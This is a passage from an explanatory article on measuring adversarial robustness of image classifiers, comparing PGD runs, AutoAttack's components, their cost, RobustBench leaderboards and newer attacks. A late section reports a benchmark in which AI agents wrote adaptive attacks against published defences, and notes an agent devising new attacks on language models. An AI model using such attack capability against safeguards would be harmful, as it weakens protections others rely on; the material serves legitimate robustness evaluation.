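| ImageNet | ViT-B-ConvStem | 3 | 3.66 | 578 | 41.7% |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 3 | 3.84 | 72 | 91.8% |
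| CIFAR-100 | Improving_edm | 2 | 7.96 | 1,000 | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | XCiT-L12 | 3 | 3.23 | 37 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 3 | 2.95 | 34 | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Improving_trades | 3 | 7.54 | 1,000 | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carmon2019 | 3 | 4.77 | 442 | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | XCiT-L12 | 3 | 4.52 | 40 | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | R18_ddpm | 3 | 3.18 | 33 | 96.4% |

Three steps of ε/4 from the clean image can move a pixel by at most 3ε/4, so at least half of the broken images would have failed even if the limit had been 3ε/4 instead of ε.

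The mean and the median together also restrict how many images can have needed more than ten steps. Take the last model in the table and suppose that the share s of late failures was as large as possible. Then half of the broken images failed at step 1, the late ones failed at step 11, and the rest failed at step 3, the lowest number that the median allows. The mean gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3 + 8s = 3.18,$$

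so s is about 15%, and the first ten steps found at least 85% of the errors that 1,000 steps found. The same calculation gives at least 76% for eight of the twelve models. The real shares are probably much higher, since failures are unlikely to fall in this extreme pattern. A standard ten-step run, which checks only its last image, may find slightly fewer.

In eleven of the twelve models the mean is higher than the median, because a few images take very long to break. On Improving_edm, the attack broke 4,028 of 10,000 images in a mean of 7.96 steps. If most of them took about three steps, either 20 images that took almost 1,000 steps each or about 200 that took 100 steps each would raise the mean to that level. Stopping after ten steps would overstate robust accuracy relative to the long run by 0.2 points in the first case and 2 points in the second, and the mean alone isn't enough to tell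 which case is true.

These late successes also show that the attack can fail for hundreds of steps on an image that does have an adversarial example inside the box. Some of the images on which it failed for all 1,000 steps may have one too.

### When the attack goes round in circles

Doldo and colleagues noticed that the attack often returns to an earlier image. With a fixed step size and a deterministic model, each image determines the next, so the attack then repeats the same sequence of images forever. If none of those images fools the model, running the attack for more steps won't help.

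The simplest cycle has two points. With only two pixels, the box is a square. If the loss peaks just outside the square's right edge, the attack can reach that edge slightly below the point closest to the peak. The gradient there points right and up, so the next step moves the image by α in both directions, and projection undoes the move to the right. The image is now slightly above the closest point, where the gradient points right and down, so the following step returns it to where it was. The attack alternates between these two positions, α apart, and never reaches the closest point.

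Real cycles involve thousands of pixels. In one example on CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the signs of successive gradients settled at about 0.7. Since each sign is +1 or −1, this means about 15% of them flipped at every step. In a two-point cycle, the pixels whose signs don't flip must be at the edge of their permitted range, because otherwise repeated steps in the same direction would move them.

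Doldo and colleagues detect cycles by storing a short numerical fingerprint of every change and stopping when one recurs. The robust accuracy is exactly the same as with all 1,000 steps. Stopping early cut the number of steps by over 90% on seven models and by 89.9% on an eighth. On two others it cut the number by less than 2%, because most of their unbroken images completed no cycle within 1,000 steps. The checks made the runs on those two models slightly slower. The method does not work for attacks with momentum, where the next step also depends on earlier ones.

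Very long runs often achieve little because the attack starts to cycle. On several models, a 1,000-step attack usually generates no new inputs after 30 to 90 steps. Cycling starts too late to explain why accuracy levels off before step ten. Even on the model where it starts soonest, the median unbroken image took 33 steps to reach a cycle, so cycle detection would save almost no computation in PGD-10.

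### Loss curves and steps to failure

A loss curve shows when an attack levels off, but not how many errors it has found. Durgule compared loss curves with the step at which a network first misclassifies each image, using three small networks trained on the Fashion-MNIST clothing images. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with perturbation limits of 0.1 and 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For each network, Durgule recorded a 20-step attack with a limit of 0.1 on 3,000 correctly classified images.

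At a limit of 0.1, the average loss of the two adversarially trained networks rose slowly and ended at similar values, 0.388 and 0.440. Their robust accuracies at that limit are also close, at 73.0% and 75.3%, so their loss curves should be similar. The difference of almost 60 points that Durgule emphasises, between 8.4% and 68.2%, is for a limit of 0.2. The experiment therefore does not show that loss curves hide large differences in robustness.

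However, the average loss hides the number of errors. Both final losses are below 0.69, and any single image with a loss that low is classified correctly. Yet Durgule's accuracy figures imply that the attack, with three restarts, made the two networks misclassify about 15% and 11% of the images they had initially classified correctly. For example, 100 images that each have a loss of 0.38 contain no errors. If 85 of them instead had a loss of 0.2 and 15 had a loss of 1.4, the average would still be 0.38, but those 15 could all be misclassified.

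In a record of steps to failure, the failures through step 10 are the errors a ten-step attack would find if it stopped at the first error, and the later failures are the ones it would miss. The normally trained network mostly failed after the first step. Failures in the network trained at 0.1 were spread over many steps, and with the network trained at 0.2, many images had not failed after all twenty steps.

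The study also contains a counterexample to the simple explanation that the loss is nearly linear. If it were, successive gradients should point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. At the first step, the similarity was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 but only 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, although the second was slightly more robust. Durgule suggests that the larger training limit flattened the loss around the clean image, so the attack found a stable direction only later. The result comes from one small architecture on an easy dataset, but it shows that adversarial training does not always make the first gradient a reliable direction for the attack.

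### The sign function and the step size

Yang and colleagues also ran the attack with the raw gradient, multiplied by a tuned constant, instead of its sign. After one step, the raw version was stronger, reducing robust accuracy to 58.74%, compared with 65.51% for the sign version. The two were level after three steps, and after seven the sign version was stronger, with 43.19% compared with 44.54%. The raw version's early lead may partly reflect the starting points, since it started from the clean image and the sign version from a random one. By the seventh step the starting point hardly mattered, as the sign version reached 43.2% from a random start and 43.27% from the clean image.

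Taking the sign of the gradient lets even pixels with small gradients reach the limit. After seven steps, 87% of pixels had reached it, compared with 59% with the raw gradient. Yang and colleagues attribute the sign's advantage to these larger changes, and support this with a theorem for a small network, in which the size of a step's change sets an upper bound on the gain in loss. But an upper bound does not show that larger changes produce larger gains. Their own alternative attack, which adds up raw gradients without clipping the running total, had only 71% of pixels at the limit but lowered accuracy slightly further, to 42.88%, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

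Using the sign of the gradient helps more when the box is larger. On another ResNet-18, seven steps with the sign beat seven with the raw gradient by 1.3 points at ε = 8/255 and by 4.9 points at 16/255.

The step size affects how soon the attack levels off and the loss it reaches. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at very small sizes, which did not give better final results. At ε/100, a ten-step attack would use only a tenth of the permitted change.

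No fixed step size was best for every model. Steps of 2ε, which move each pixel to one edge of its interval, did significantly worse than smaller steps on most models but did best on a few defences. Croce and Hein suspect that those defences distort the loss so much that an "informed random search" works better than following the gradient. They also found that an attack that shrinks its steps as it runs reached a higher loss than any fixed size, so the fixed-size runs had plateaued below the maximum.

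### Convergence does not prove robustness

Errors can remain even when more steps stop finding them. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a way of reusing adversarial examples in training, reports that extra steps and restarts barely lowered its model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It interprets this as evidence that the attack is close to its full strength and that the model is free of gradient masking, a defect that makes gradients useless to an attack. The result supports the claim about this attack's strength, but it doesn't rule out gradient masking. Longer runs and restarts use the same loss and the same kind of gradient, so masking that makes a ten-step attack fail can also make a thousand-step attack fail.

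Croce and Hein give an example in which PGD hardly changes the image. One CIFAR-10 defence was so confident in the correct class that rounding set the gradient to zero for almost every pixel. PGD left those pixels unchanged, so even 100 steps were ineffective. Dividing the network's scores by a constant, which changes none of its predictions, restored the gradient, and PGD then found many more errors.

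Even on a model with useful gradients, an attack can converge and still miss adversarial examples. If it cycles, that combination of starting point, loss and step size will never succeed on the image, but another might. Qin and colleagues tested an adversarially trained Wide ResNet with a strong attack that always targeted the highest-scoring wrong class, and measured a robust accuracy of 55.26%. When they targeted each wrong class separately, robust accuracy fell to 49.79%, so the first attack had missed adversarial examples for more than 5% of the test images.

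## What does AutoAttack do differently, and how close does it come to the truth?

PGD-10 uses the same loss, step size and kind of search on every image, so extra steps do not help where that combination fails. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, varies all three. It runs two versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The tester chooses only the perturbation limit. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still described AutoAttack as the standard tool of the field's reference benchmark.

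### Setting the step size during the attack

Croce and Hein call their version of PGD Auto-PGD, or APGD. It begins with steps long enough to explore the whole box and ends with short ones that search around the best image so far. Each update has two parts:

$$z^{(k+1)} = \Pi\!\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\!\left(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

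The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size η. The second adds momentum by combining three quarters of that step with a quarter of the previous movement. Suppose a pixel has just moved up by 8 units and the ordinary step would now move it down by 8. The pixel moves by 0.75 × (−8) + 0.25 × 8 = −4, which is half the ordinary step.

The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of a pixel's interval. In a run of 100 steps, APGD reviews it after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves it in either of two cases:

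- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last review, and the highest loss found has not risen since.

The second rule helps the attack escape cycles like those Doldo and colleagues observed. After each halving, APGD continues from the image with the highest loss so far. At the end, it returns the highest-loss image it found, whereas standard PGD returns the last one. At ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and shrinks to 2/255, the usual size in PGD-10, after step 57 at the earliest.

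The reviews fall at fixed fractions of the total number of steps, so a longer run explores for longer. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. With ordinary PGD, a 1,000-step run is a 100-step run that continues for another 900 steps.

### A loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores

AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy, from a single starting point. For its other APGD runs it uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). "Logits" is another word for the scores z:

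$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the input correctly and positive when it misclassifies it.

Adding a constant c to every score leaves each difference unchanged, because (z_y + c) − (z_i + c) = z_y − z_i. Multiplying every score by a positive constant a multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by a, so the ratio stays the same. Neither operation changes the order of the scores, so neither changes a prediction. The example below has three classes, with the correct one listed first.

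| Scores | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.14 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 15, 13, 11 | 0.14 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100 | 0 after rounding | −200 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, as it did for the overconfident CIFAR-10 defence in the previous section. The margin loss grows with the scores, but the attack uses only the sign of its gradient, so only an extreme rescaling could interfere with it.

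The denominator also makes the attack concentrate on one competing class, because the loss for a correctly classified image is highest when the top two scores are close together and the third is far below. In tests on 43 models, the margin loss left as much as 21 points more robust accuracy than DLR but never more than 5 points less, so DLR is the safer choice for an attack that runs without tuning.

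The same tests separate the effect of the loss from that of the step size. Each attack had 100 steps and five restarts, and the figures are average robust accuracies:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, steps of ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Automatic step sizes lowered the average by 1 to 2 points. Replacing cross-entropy lowered it by 4 to 5, although a new loss often helps less on a sound model.

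### A separate run for each target class

An untargeted attack can keep pushing towards one wrong class when another would have been easier to reach. AutoAttack therefore runs APGD nine times, each time with a different target class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4}\right)}$$

The denominator has to change because the target may be the class with the third-highest score. With the original denominator, the fraction would then be (z_{π₁} − z_{π₃})/(z_{π₁} − z_{π₃}) for every correctly classified image, so the loss would always equal −1 and its gradient would be zero. Replacing z_{π₃} in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores avoids this.

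AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. Croce and Hein compared the nine targeted runs with five untargeted runs from random starts, and the targeted runs left a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On the Wide ResNet of Rice and colleagues, accuracy was 55.72% after the untargeted runs and 53.43% after the targeted ones. The targeted runs used more steps, 900 against 500, but the plateaus described in the previous section make it unlikely that 400 more untargeted steps would have closed the difference.

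### FAB and Square Attack

PGD searches only inside the box for an image with a higher loss. FAB, short for "fast adaptive boundary", instead searches for the nearest image that the network misclassifies, and succeeds if that image is within ε of the original.

To see how it estimates the distance, suppose that the scores were linear in the pixels. If every pixel moves by d in the direction that most reduces the correct class's lead over class t, the lead shrinks by d times the sum of the absolute gradient values. The two classes draw level at

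$$d_t = \frac{z_y - z_t}{\sum_j \left| \partial (z_y - z_t)/\partial x_j \right|}$$

Suppose that class A trails the correct class by 2 points and has a sum of 50, while class B trails by 3 points and has a sum of 100. Dividing each gap by its sum gives distances of 0.04 for A and 0.03 for B, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031, only class B is within reach, although class A has the higher score.

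Real scores are not linear, so FAB moves towards the estimated boundary, recomputes the gradient and repeats this for 100 iterations per target. AutoAttack uses the same number of targets for FAB as for APGD. The original, untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every class's score at each iteration, which takes too much computation and memory with 100 or 1,000 classes. Because FAB uses gradients of the scores rather than the loss, it can still succeed on some models whose loss gradients are useless.

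Square Attack needs only the network's scores. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. Each of its 5,000 attempts takes one forward pass. Random search is less efficient than following a good gradient, but it works even when the gradient is zero or misleading.

### How the results combine

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly at the start and all four attacks fail. These are Croce and Hein's results for some adversarially trained networks, at ε = 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.3 on MNIST:

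| Network | Dataset | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Wong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
| Rice and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 20.57% | 18.98% | 19.24% | 23.57% | 18.95% |
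| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

In the four CIFAR rows, targeted APGD finds almost all the adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds, and the other attacks together lower accuracy by at most another 0.24 percentage points. On MNIST, the gradient-free attack is the strongest.

The ensemble matters most on unusual models. Across 49 models, targeted APGD was always less than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks. FAB fell behind by as much as 59 points, Square Attack by 70 and APGD with cross-entropy by 89, so using any one of these three alone would have badly overestimated the robustness of some models. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original publication for all but one of the 49 models, and for 13 of them it was lower by more than 10 points.

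### The cost

An image that survives goes through every attack in full:

| Attack | Gradient iterations | Queries without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | – |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 900 | – |
| FAB | 900 | – |
| Square Attack | – | 5,000 |
| AutoAttack in total | 1,900 | 5,000 |
| PGD-10, one start | 10 | – |

AutoAttack therefore needs 190 times as many gradient iterations as PGD-10, plus the queries. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) count 9,727 individual passes through the network, of which 1,900 are backward and 7,827 are forward, including the extra forward passes in FAB. PGD-10 takes ten of each, plus one forward pass to classify the result, so AutoAttack needs about 460 times as many passes for an image that survives every attack.

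Images that an attack breaks need fewer passes, because the four attacks run in sequence and each one receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Most of the computation therefore goes to the survivors, and a more robust model takes longer to test. If 48.5% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images survive, they alone require about 47 million passes. An epoch of ten-step adversarial training takes 1.1 million passes, so one AutoAttack evaluation uses as much computation as about 43 epochs of this training. An epoch of single-step training takes only 0.2 million passes, so 100 such epochs need less than half the computation of the evaluation. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also reports that AutoAttack often takes longer than training the model.

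Some researchers shorten AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB on the grounds that it is much less effective than the other attacks, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, and tests a fixed quarter of the images (2,500). The resulting accuracies are about half a percentage point above the published ones. The choice of images alone could produce a difference of that size, so the difference doesn't reliably show how much the shorter attack misses.

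### Where a five-point gap comes from

Pang and colleagues tested one adversarially trained ResNet-18 in enough ways to split the gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack into parts. All the PGD runs used a step size of 2/255.

| Attack on the same network | Robust accuracy | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10, cross-entropy, 5 starts | 53.58% | – |
| PGD-1000, cross-entropy, 10 starts | 52.31% | 1.27 |
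| PGD-1000, margin loss, 10 starts | 50.55% | 1.76 |
| AutoAttack | 48.51% | 2.04 |

Of the 5.07-point gap, more steps and restarts account for a quarter, the change of loss for about a third, and the rest of AutoAttack for the other two fifths. PGD-1000 with five starts reached 52.41%, so the additional starts contributed only 0.1 points of the drop from steps and restarts, and the additional steps contributed the rest.

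Ten runs of 1,000 steps require 10,000 gradient computations for an image that survives, about five times as many as AutoAttack. They still left accuracy 3.8 points higher than AutoAttack did, which shows that more computation achieves little when every run uses the same loss.

The last drop is the combined effect of the automatic step size, the nine targets, FAB and Square Attack. Pang and colleagues did not test these separately, but most of the drop probably comes from the targets. On Rice and colleagues' Wide ResNet, the targeted runs accounted for all but 0.01 points of AutoAttack's result.

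These shares depend on the order of the changes, because different attacks break many of the same images and each image counts only towards the first change that breaks it. If a tester switched to nine targets before adding steps, some images that now count towards the steps or the loss would count towards the targets instead, but the total would still be 5.07 points.

They also depend on the model. Pang and colleagues ran the same attacks on versions of the network that they had trained with label smoothing:

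| Label smoothing | Steps and restarts | Loss | Rest of AutoAttack | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 1.76 | 2.04 | 5.07 |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 2.02 | 1.70 | 5.02 |
| 0.4 | 1.17 | 2.52 | 1.61 | 5.30 |

The whole gap hardly changes, but the share due to the loss rises from about a third to almost half. The loss can matter much less on large ImageNet models. With 100 steps of PGD on Swin-L, Xie and colleagues measured 59.47% accuracy with cross-entropy and 59.31% with the margin loss. On ConvNeXt-L the margin loss was weaker, leaving 58.63% accuracy compared with 58.42% for cross-entropy. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 57.26% on Swin-L and 56.42% on ConvNeXt-L, so replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss would have removed little or none of the gap.

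### How tight is AutoAttack?

Like any attack, AutoAttack gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, while a proof of robustness gives a lower bound. Croce and Hein's evaluation includes an MNIST network trained to make such proofs possible. Its designers had verified a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so AutoAttack overstated the network's robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. The designers' own attack had given 96.38%.

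Few networks can be checked this closely. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (*RobustBench*, 2021) note that provable lower bounds are often far too low, especially for networks that were not trained with such bounds in mind. For most networks, the only available test is to look for a stronger attack.

RobustBench collects the results of this search in public leaderboards. AutoAttack is the common test, and it is run independently of the model's designers where possible. Each entry also lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other reported evaluation. Croce and colleagues exclude models with zero gradients, models whose output is random, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, because such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust.

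In April 2026, the CIFAR-100 leaderboard had 38 entries, and four of them had a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack result:

| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known | Attack behind the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to a WideResNet-70-16 | 44.78% | 42.25% | APGD with substitute gradients |
| MixedNUTS | 41.91% | 41.80% | Adaptive AutoAttack |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 38.83% | 38.77% | MALT |
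| WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 42.66% | MALT |

MeanSparse adds an operation to a network that has already had adversarial training, in this case the WideResNet-70-16 in the last row. Under AutoAttack, the modified network scored 2.11 points higher than the original. The attack that lowered the figure runs APGD with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses the real operation in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with a similar one that has a more useful gradient. Under this attack, the modified network scores 0.41 points below the original. Both best known figures are upper bounds, so this does not prove that MeanSparse does harm, but it removes the evidence for a gain.

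The 34 unchanged entries are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look, because a figure changes only if someone runs a stronger attack and the leaderboard records the result. For example, Melamed and colleagues measured 36.81% on another WideResNet-70-16, but RobustBench still lists that model at 36.88%.

### The reliability flag

AutoAttack automatically warns when its results may be unreliable. An attack that uses the network's gradients should do at least as well as a random search, so if a random search finds many additional errors, that suggests the gradients are misleading. AutoAttack gives the warning when Square Attack, which searches at random, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, and the leaderboard marks the entry as potentially unreliable.

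The rule came from one CIFAR-10 defence on which Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. The defence's designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack had removed most of the overestimate, but its figure was still more than twice the one from the longer search.

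An entry without a flag can also be wrong. The leaderboard does not flag MeanSparse, despite the later drop of 2.53 points. The flag detects cases where random search succeeds and gradient attacks fail, so it misses adversarial examples that neither finds.

### Stronger general attacks

Since 2020, researchers have designed attacks that beat AutoAttack without being tailored to a particular model, but these attacks are only slightly stronger against ordinary adversarially trained networks.

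Melamed and colleagues changed only the choice of target classes. On ImageNet, AutoAttack targets the nine highest-scoring of the 999 wrong classes. As in the example of classes A and B, the class with the highest score need not be the easiest to reach. Their method, MALT, takes the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, divides the gap between each one's score and the predicted class's score by the size of the difference between the two scores' gradients, and attacks the nine classes with the smallest ratios. In one successful attack, the target had only the 52nd-highest score. FAB relies on the same idea but re-estimates the boundary at every iteration, while MALT makes one estimate at the original image. MALT's estimate works to the extent that the scores are nearly linear over the distances involved.

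MALT needs 1,900 passes per surviving image, a fifth as many as AutoAttack. On four CIFAR-100 models and five ImageNet models, it broke every image that AutoAttack broke and lowered robust accuracy by up to 0.07 points more. It was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast on CIFAR-100.

Xie and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their probability margin attack (PMA) maximises p_max − p_y, where p_max is the highest probability among the wrong classes. The gradient of this loss is

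$$p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla_x \log p_{\max}$$

The first term lowers the probability of the correct class, and the second raises the probability of the most likely incorrect class. The ordinary margin loss adds the same two gradients with equal weights, because log p_max − log p_y = z_max − z_y. PMA weights them by the current probabilities.

A single 100-step run of PMA came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 models tested and took about 3% as long. Combining PMA with targeted APGD gave a lower accuracy than AutoAttack on every model, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, and took a quarter as long.

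Xie and colleagues also pooled 17 attacks on ten of the most robust CIFAR-10 models. For nine of them, accuracy under the pooled attacks was 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack. For the tenth, it was 0.99 points lower, at 67.07% instead of 68.06%. That model blends the outputs of several networks to gain clean accuracy, which makes it the least conventional design of the ten.

AutoAttack also nearly matched an earlier, much longer attack. Qin and colleagues had tested one of their CIFAR-10 networks with 180 restarts of 200 steps each and reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack gave 52.84% with about a twentieth as many gradient iterations.

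Many attacks stop at nearly the same figure, which is reassuring, but most of them follow gradients of the same scores and could miss the same adversarial examples. AttackBench, the benchmark for attacks in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), has the same limitation. It rates each attack by how close it comes, within a fixed number of forward and backward passes, to the best result of all the attacks tested. That is a demanding standard, but an attack outside the tested set could still do better. New attacks continue to appear, including the white-box attack in *SDM* (2026).

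### Adaptive attacks and attacks written by AI agents

To design an adaptive attack, a researcher works out why standard attacks fail against one particular defence and changes the gradient, the loss or the search accordingly, as with the substitute gradients for MeanSparse. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. So although AutoAttack's errors are small on conventional networks, they may be larger on a new kind of defence.

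Adaptive attacks take skilled work, which is one reason many models are never tested with them. In early 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this work. They collected 51 implementations of defences from research code and 24 simpler ones from a teaching course. The agent received the code and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images within the permitted limit. It succeeded if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its original value.

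The best results were 11 of the 51 research defences, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 18 of the 24 teaching examples, with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent worked through four stages, and the number of research defences that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed fell at each one:

| Stage | Research defences completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
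| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working PGD attack | 11 |

Most failures happened before the attack itself began. Many defences process the image in ways that have no simple gradient, and some depend on obsolete software. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow library. Where gradients existed but pointed in useless directions, the agent never found a way to fix them, though fixing them is often the main task of an adaptive attack.

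The successes do not prove that the published defences are broken, because Carlini and colleagues may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some of them. Published attacks on some of the defences could also have been in the models' training data, although giving the agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, and AI agents have become far more capable since then. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent wrote new algorithms for attacking language models, and they outperformed the existing ones. Current agents could therefore probably achieve much higher success rates against image classifiers than the agents of early 2025 did.

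## How far above or below AutoAttack does the ten-step figure fall?

On ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, PGD-10 usually gives a robust accuracy 3 to 7 percentage points higher than AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues ran both attacks on networks with different architectures and training methods, using five random starts for PGD-10:

| Network | Training | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
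| WRN-34-10 | Standard adversarial training | 56.60% | 52.19% | 4.41 |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 57.45% | 53.80% | 3.65 |
| WRN-34-10 | FastAT | 48.48% | 44.06% | 4.42 |
| WRN-34-10 | FreeAT | 48.90% | 45.66% | 3.24 |
| WRN-34-20 | Standard, weight decay 0.0001 | 49.74% | 47.58% | 2.16 |
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 53.58% | 48.51% | 5.07 |
| ResNet-18 | Standard, Adam optimiser | 48.87% | 44.04% | 4.83 |
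| ResNet-18 | Standard, shortened training attack | 53.22% | 46.04% | 7.18 |

WRN stands for Wide ResNet, and the two numbers give its depth and width. FastAT is the single-step training method of Wong and colleagues, and FreeAT uses each gradient pass both to change the images and to update the weights. TRADES trains the network on the original images and adds a penalty when its class probabilities for an attacked image differ from those for the original. It creates the attacked images by maximising this difference (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*), whereas PGD-10 normally maximises cross-entropy.

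Small differences between these gaps mean little. A gap of 4.41 points is 441 of the 10,000 test images. If AutoAttack breaks every image that PGD-10 breaks, the standard error of such a gap is about 0.2 points, so two networks' gaps must differ by about 0.6 points before chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Retraining a network with a new random seed adds further variation.

### Training method and settings

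Weight decay affects the gap more than the choice between standard training and TRADES. With standard training on WRN-34-10, the gap was 3.02 points at a weight decay of 0.0001, 3.36 at 0.0002 and 4.41 at 0.0005. On WRN-34-20, the gaps at the same weight decays were 2.16, 2.36 and 4.31 points. When Pang and colleagues used the same settings for both methods, the gap was 0.4 to 1.1 points smaller with TRADES at a weight decay of 0.0005 and about 0.3 points larger at 0.0002.

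Networks with little weight decay also start to overfit earlier, which may be why their gaps are small. Two older networks, which Croce and Hein attacked with 100 steps of PGD from five starts, fit that explanation. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, whose training method had no early stopping, kept 44.83% accuracy under PGD and 44.04% under AutoAttack, a gap of 0.79 points. Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network kept 20.57% and 18.95%, a gap of 1.62 points.

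Most of the 9-point gap between the published figure for the CIFAR-100 network and its AutoAttack accuracy probably comes from comparing two different checkpoints. The 28.1% that Rice and colleagues reported was the robust accuracy of their best checkpoint, which had a clean accuracy of 52.7%. The weights that Croce and Hein tested had a clean accuracy of 53.83%, much closer to the 54.1% at the end of training, when robust accuracy had fallen to 21.4%.

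Architecture affected the gap less than weight decay did. Across six convolutional designs trained with the same settings, the gap ranged from 4.41 points for WRN-34-10 to 5.38 for DPN-26.

Pang and colleagues found the widest gaps between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy when they stopped the training attack soon after the network made an error. On a ResNet-18, three versions of this method kept PGD-10 accuracy within 1 point of standard training and raised clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points. AutoAttack accuracy fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points, which widened the gap from 5.07 points to between 6.05 and 7.18.

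Newer single-step methods have similar gaps. On CIFAR-10, 19 of the 21 methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark have gaps between 4.0 and 7.1 points. Multi-step adversarial training has the smallest, at 4.02 points without weight averaging and 4.56 with it. The single-step methods in this group range from 5.2 to 7.1. But FastAT and standard training had almost identical gaps on WRN-34-10, so single-step training does not always widen the gap.

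The other two methods, SSAT and ELLE, are single-step methods with average gaps of 14.07 and 18.28 points. SSAT's gap is consistent across the three random seeds, but ELLE's runs differ widely. ELLE's AutoAttack accuracy has a mean of 32.46% and a standard deviation of 25.27 points. If two of the runs gave similar results, their accuracy would be about 47% and the third run's about 3%. The same calculation gives the third run a PGD-10 accuracy of at least 46%, so its gap would be more than 40 points, while the other two runs would have ordinary gaps.

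Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, propose a single-step training method that changes pixels with small gradients less than the others. For a WRN-28-10 trained this way, they report 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts and 42.43% under AutoAttack. This gap of almost 9 points needs similar care because the two figures seem to come from different training runs. The clean accuracy is 81.67% in the run with the PGD-50 result and 79.81% in the one with the AutoAttack result.

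The same study gives a more reliable comparison for a ResNet-18 that Mehouachi and Jabari trained under Pan and Yao's protocol:

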